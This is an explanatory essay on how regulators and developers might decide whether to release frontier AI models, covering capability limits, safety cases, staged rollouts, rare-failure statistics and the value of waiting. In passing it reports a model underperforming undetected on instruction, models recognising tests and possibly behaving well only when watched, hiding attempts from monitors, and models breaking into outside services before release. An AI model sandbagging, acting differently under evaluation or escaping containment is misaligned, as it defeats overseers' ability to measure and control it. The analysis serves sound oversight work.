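Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, can surpass them. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the companies would agree on these limits among themselves.

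Parekh points out that the essay specifies no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI does not oppose government rules in general. In September, Lehane called for mandatory federal requirements and said that the laboratories now "largely set their own rules". But Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the new proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is harsh, but a limit that the companies can raise whenever they find their own safeguards sufficient restrains them little more than their existing policies do.

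The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing evenly among four words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would presumably set a minimum perplexity.

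The measure is cheap to run and works on any text, so it is attractive for comparing companies. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate on it, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its text prediction.

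A developer could also raise a model's perplexity on purpose. If a model gives the likelier of two words a probability of 90 per cent, and that word is correct, its perplexity is 1.11. If the developer flattens the probabilities to 60 and 40 per cent, the perplexity rises to 1.67, but a model that always picks the likelier word still gives the same answer. An inspector with access to the model could detect this, which is another reason to want an outside enforcer. Perplexity is also a poor measure of ability relative to people, because even small language models predict text better than people do.

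Tests of specific dangers, such as the ones Amodei wants, are closer to what matters, but they can miss capabilities. OpenAI's governance framework treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since better tools or prompts may later bring out more. Astra also underperformed without being detected when testers told it to. An agency could therefore clear a model that is already past the threshold, so it would need the power to reverse its decision later.

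The table's third column lists what developers must disclose or demonstrate, and the fourth describes the power to refuse or stop a model.

| Regime or proposal | Approval before release? | What the developer must disclose or show | Who can refuse, halt or recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No | Why it judges the systemic risk acceptable; serious incidents | The Commission, with fines behind its requests |
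| California, SB 53 | No | Framework, risk summaries, incidents within 15 days | Nobody under this law |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Framework, incidents within 72 hours | Nobody, since the amendments removed the ban |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 2027 | No | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Nobody under this law |
| Federal executive order | No | Early access for up to a month, if the developer agrees | Nobody under this order |
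| US export controls | No general requirement | No published safety standard | The federal government, as in June 2026 |
| California courts | No | Evidence in the case | A judge, by injunction |
| Amodei's proposal | The government could block a release | Risk assessments from the start of training; safeguards that match capability | A government agency, including during training |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | No approving body named | Sufficient safeguards before each new limit | No enforcer named |

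## Which precedents hold for frontier models, and which do not?

The decisions that turned out well in other fields relied on features of the systems that frontier models only partly share. The first automated lane-keeping systems were limited to motorways and speeds of up to 60 km/h. Waymo's crashes were easy to count. Sizewell B had an independent fallback, and IDx-DR's maker could not alter the software during its trial. NHTSA could compare Zoox's brakes with those of an ordinary car, and California could order Cruise's cars off the road.

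Researchers disagree about how far precedents from other dangerous industries apply to frontier models. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) report that some would transfer those industries' controls with only minor changes, while others would add continuous monitoring after release. Kierans and colleagues prefer to match each instrument to the kind of harm it handles best.

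Much depends on how people access the model. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests. In internal deployment, only the developer's staff and systems use the model. With downloadable weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

| Feature | Hosted model | Internal deployment | Downloadable weights |
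|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded use | Partly, through limits on users and tools | Yes, while isolation holds | No |
| Countable harms | Misbehaviour in conversations, but little of what follows | The developer can log everything; outsiders see little | Hardly any |
| Independent fallback | Monitors, mostly other AI models | Monitors and physical isolation | Only what each user installs |
| Stable version | Only if the developer freezes it | Rarely, during development | The original file, but anyone can retrain a copy |
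| Comparison standard | Earlier models, none with an accepted safety case for dangerous capabilities | The same | Weights that are already public |
| Ability to recall | Within hours, but not what users already have | Quick, unless the model has reached other systems | None |

Even a hosted model with fixed weights may not behave consistently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI may have caused some of this variation by changing the model's standing instructions. A measured rate may therefore be wrong two months later.

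Switching off a hosted model does not undo what it has already done. For example, an attacker keeps the instructions the model wrote. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem with coding agents. A company can withdraw the agent, but its code may already be in products that customers have bought.

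### What carries over from each response

Refusal depends on the fewest of these features. If a model's weights will be downloadable, the authority can only refuse before they are published. The refusal at Darlington led to a licence because Ontario Hydro could obtain the missing evidence, but nobody knows what evidence would be enough for a dangerous frontier model, so a refusal could last for years. It might also achieve less than the authority intended, because a developer barred from releasing a model can still use it internally, perhaps to build the next one. Kierans and colleagues warn that regulators may never see such use.

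Exemptions transfer badly to frontier models because they usually depend on a comparison with a system that already complies. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, but nobody had shown that the predecessor was safe enough. Such comparisons can also miss a rise in total incidents. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it five times as many tasks, there will be 2.5 times as many incidents. A comparison is more useful when a developer is deciding whether to release the weights of a model that is no more capable than those already public, since attackers can already download an equivalent.

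Some industries accept a new risk if the operator reduces another by at least as much. A developer might similarly argue that a model helps defenders more than attackers. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no settled way to add up risks as different as cyberattacks, biological weapons and discrimination. The administrative conditions of exemptions transfer more easily, because an authority can attach caps, expiry dates and reporting duties to a hosted model.

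Operating limits partly carry over. A developer can't list every situation a general-purpose model will meet, but it can restrict who uses the model and which tools the model can use. Buhl and colleagues expect that safety cases for more capable models may have to cover specific applications instead of general release.

Sizewell B's fallback is harder to reproduce. Its secondary system contained no computers, whereas a frontier model's monitor is usually another AI model, perhaps from the same company. That monitor may overlook the same things as the model it monitors. The closest equivalents to hard-wiring are simple barriers, such as a missing network connection or a payment that only a person can authorise. These suit internal deployment, although OpenAI's two containment failures in 2026 show that engineers can get isolation wrong. They are less practical for an agent that must work on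 the open internet.

Staged rollouts suit hosted models if the failures are frequent and easy to see. They don't work for published weights, because the first stage already gives people a permanent copy. A developer can host a model for some months and then publish the weights if the results are good. But the hosted stage tests the model with its safeguards on, and people who download the weights can remove those safeguards.

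### A failure that happens once in a billion tasks

Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every billion tasks, at random. A developer that runs a million tests has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it. If users then give the model a billion tasks a day, the failure will happen about once a day.

| Use of the model | Number of tasks | Chance that the failure occurs at least once |
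|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1% rollout for 30 days | 300 million | 26% |
| 1% rollout for 300 days | 3 billion | 95% |
| Full release for one day | 1 billion | 63% |

A month at 1 per cent will most likely produce no failures. By the rule of three, a month without failures rules out only failure rates above one in 100 million. A rate of one in 100 million would still mean ten failures a day after full release. If reviewers recognise only half of the failures, the chance of discovering the problem in the first month falls to 14 per cent.

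Staging is still worthwhile if each failure does limited damage. In 300 days at 1 per cent, the failure would happen about three times, compared with about 300 times under full release. But if a single failure would be catastrophic, the 26 per cent is the chance that the rollout itself causes the catastrophe. Operating experience alone could not provide reassurance in time. A developer would need 30 million years without a catastrophe to show that the risk is within one in ten million a year, the illustrative limit that Buhl and colleagues use.

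A developer can learn more by counting near misses. Suppose the model attempts something catastrophic in one task per million, and the safeguards stop all but one attempt in 1,000. The harm again occurs once in a billion tasks, but the safeguards would stop about 300 attempts during the month at 1 per cent. That gives the developer ample warning if it records them and is willing to halt the deployment. But nobody counts the attempts the safeguards miss, so a model that hides its attempts well would produce a reassuring record.

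The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Williams and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The model may recognise a test when asked without acting on that recognition during the test itself. In the tests for misaligned behaviour, its reasoning mentioned such testing in roughly 1 to 27 per cent of cases.

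A future model might behave well whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised 98.9 per cent of tests, only 11,000 in a million could reveal how it behaves when it does not think it is being tested. A rollout to real users would avoid this problem, unless the model could also tell that the rollout was still at an early stage.

### Looking for rare failures before release

Developers can get some of the evidence a rollout would provide without exposing users to the new model. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The new model is much less likely to take these conversations for tests than it is with conventional test prompts.

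The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming it would behave like its predecessor. They did beat that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and developers most need to know about kinds that change this much.

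Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and online services, and letting an unreleased agent use live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had another model imitate those systems' responses. When that model had access to the original code and records of past sessions, an AI judge could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Developers could also use this method before internal deployment.

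A million replayed conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a test set. For each question, they measure the probability p of a harmful answer, even if the model has not yet given one. They then track how the highest p grows as they add questions. In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p for the worst question by a constant.

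Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. The negative base-10 logarithm of that chance has fallen from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in questions, it reaches 1.69 at 100,000, so the worst of those questions should produce a harmful answer about 2 per cent of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

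The method has been tested over increases of up to a thousandfold, which would extend a million tests to a billion tasks, or one day's use in the example. It also assumes that later questions resemble the test questions, but real attackers adapt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the original is ten million times less likely to give it, the original gives it about once in a billion. The method estimates how likely a harmful answer is for a particular question, so evaluators still have to think of which questions to test.

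### Should a safety case decide the release?

Buhl and colleagues argue that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can produce an adequate safety case. Nobody can yet do so, and they see this as a reason to hold back the systems rather than drop the requirement. Critics can reply that companies will ignore a rule they cannot satisfy while their rivals keep releasing models. Although this is a weak objection to the rule itself, it is a strong reason not to leave the decision to the companies.

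Feakins and colleagues also want to keep safety cases, but think that AI researchers use the name without following enough of the method. Under most proposals for frontier models, developers argue after training that tests found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues want developers to build the case throughout the model's life, as engineers do in older industries. To address the risk of biological weapons, for example, a developer would start with the training data, then add refusals and other safeguards, and record the residual risk it accepts. Without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made.

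The comparison with engineering is limited because aircraft engineers can usually predict what a design change will do, whereas AI developers mostly find out by testing the trained model. So a safety case covering the model's whole life would be better, but it would still depend heavily on tests. Feakins and colleagues would also let the owner of a risk accept what remains once the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In Britain's offshore industry, an outside regulator checks that judgement, and a developer whose model could kill thousands of people outside the company needs at least as strict a check.

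Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI, though they don't reject the method outright. The method comes from mature technologies and is less valuable when risks are numerous, badly defined or hard to model. No safety case can rule out risks that nobody has thought of, so it may create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with severe effects. The best answer to this objection is that a company that releases a model without a safety case still relies on assumptions, which are harder to challenge because they are unwritten. Ziosi and colleagues also note that developers often leave out the safety margins that EU guidance requires, which would at least allow for tests that underestimate a model.

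A safety case can also be sound without being understood by the person who relies on it. Barrett and colleagues think this is increasingly likely because developers work under time pressure and use AI to draft documents. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the safety argument, predict what would happen if part of it were wrong, and challenge it. Decision-makers would also list what they do not understand. They should not yet approve the system if the decision depends on something on that list and they have no good reason to trust someone else's understanding of it.

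In a 12-week trial, researchers imagined a robot manufacturer that wanted to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind's published safety case was of little use to the manufacturer, partly because it covered only Google's internal use and harms much larger than the manufacturer's $10 million limit. The researchers could not justify deployment, so they changed the question to whether the manufacturer should invest in better controls and evidence.

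That outcome was sensible, but nobody took the team's tests of understanding, so the trial did not show whether the tests work. Even a decision-maker with perfect understanding may know only that the evidence is missing.

Supporters of gradual release argue that real use reveals problems that testing cannot. The Cruise crash and the school bus incidents in Austin support this argument, since years of testing had not removed either fault. The drawback is that people suffer the failures that reveal these problems. This can be acceptable if each stage is small, the failures are visible and survivable, and the developer can return to the previous stage. A release does not meet these conditions if it publishes the model's weights, which the developer cannot recall, or if it could fail catastrophically.

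### When is waiting worth its cost?

The economists Arrow and Fisher studied a similar decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to allow development that permanently changes a natural area. If people will know more later, postponing the decision has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

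*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains the idea with two time periods. Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or wait six months, by which time research will have shown whether they are safe. Let B be the benefit of having the weights public during those months, and p the probability that they are safe. The later benefit is G if they are safe, and the later harm is H if they are not.

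value of publishing now = B + pG − (1 − p)H

value of waiting = pG

Waiting is better if (1 − p)H is greater than B. The later benefit G cancels out because a developer that waits still gets it if the weights turn out to be safe.

If B is 10, G is 100, H is 200 and p is 80 per cent, publishing now is worth 50 and waiting is worth 80. A developer that ignored the chance to learn would value publication in six months at only 40, and so would publish now. The quasi-option value is the difference between 80 and 40, which is 40. If the probability of harm were below 5 per cent, publishing immediately would be better, so Arrow and Fisher's argument allows irreversible actions in some cases. If nobody did research during the six months, waiting would give up 10 and gain nothing.

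The argument changes if only taking the action can provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is any. This justifies some drilling, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. A limited hosted release is like an exploratory well, since the developer can learn how people get around the safeguards and still withdraw the model. Publishing the weights is more like developing the whole field at once.

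*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, takes from earlier research three conditions that help distinguish a real trial from the start of a full release: a credible right to choose later, limited losses in the meantime and a meaningful decision still to make. The steps of Astra's release were only a few days apart, which left little meaningful decision still to make.

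When both use and the passage of time provide information, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) recommends a cap on how fast a developer may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In the paper's model, increases in scale are irreversible, and the company either gains more from success than society does or suffers less from harm. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. A company with private reasons for caution can go more slowly, and society does at least as well as if the regulator had made every decision. The paper leaves open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

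Competition makes companies less willing to wait. Grenadier (2002) found that competition "drastically erodes the value of the option to wait" for firms deciding when to invest. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival publishes equally dangerous weights during the six months. Attackers need only one copy, so waiting prevents an expected harm of 8 instead of 40. A company that still counts the full benefit of 10 will publish.

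For the public, waiting is still better if the rival's weights are just as useful, because people will probably get the benefit anyway and the company's own release adds an expected benefit of only 2. But if every company expects the others to publish and counts the full benefit for itself, all of them publish. A legal waiting period could prevent this among the companies it covers, though not among developers abroad.

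### Conditions for a provisional permission

An authority that wanted to allow a frontier model without an accepted safety case could take most of its conditions from earlier decisions, including the ones that went wrong.

| Condition | Precedent |
|---|---|
| The permission names the users, tools and tasks it covers, and the weights stay unpublished | Road and speed limits in UN Regulation 157 |
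| It applies from the start of testing and internal deployment | OpenAI's models broke into outside services before release |
| An outside body grants it and can change or revoke it immediately | NHTSA's Operational Authorization for Zoox |
| It expires on a fixed date unless new evidence supports renewal | The two-year US vehicle exemptions, with a stricter test for renewal |
| The authority sets the criteria for expanding and stopping before each stage | Zoox's first exemption, which had no published safety criterion for lifting the cap of 50 cars |
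| The developer hands over full logs of serious incidents and near misses within a day | Cruise's incomplete account of its crash |
| At least one safeguard works without an AI model | Sizewell B's hard-wired protection system |
| Updates follow an approved plan, and the developer compares each one with the original version | The FDA's change control plans, with the comparison made explicit |
| The developer has practised a shutdown and can trace what the model has already produced | Waymo's stalled cars and Utah's prescriptions |
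| The developer carries insurance and pays for misuse that its poor security made possible | Liability rules for nuclear operators |

The insurance in the last condition would help the victims of a moderate accident and give the developer a reason to be careful, but it could not pay for a catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues explain that US law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it, and that a severe accident could cost far more.

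Permission to publish weights cannot be provisional, because the authority granting it could not enforce an expiry date or a recall once the weights are public. It would have to treat its decision as final when assessing the risks, including what people could do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

For hosted and internal models, the conditions in the table help with failures that people can survive and correct. Before the first stage, the authority needs a separate reason to believe that the model will not cause a catastrophe. The developer might show that the model is not capable enough to cause one, which was METR's judgment of Anthropic's models in July 2026, or that a simple barrier would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. If the developer can show neither, the authority could approve a smaller step, such as more research on an isolated copy, if the isolation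 is convincing. Otherwise it should refuse, as the Canadian regulator did at Darlington.
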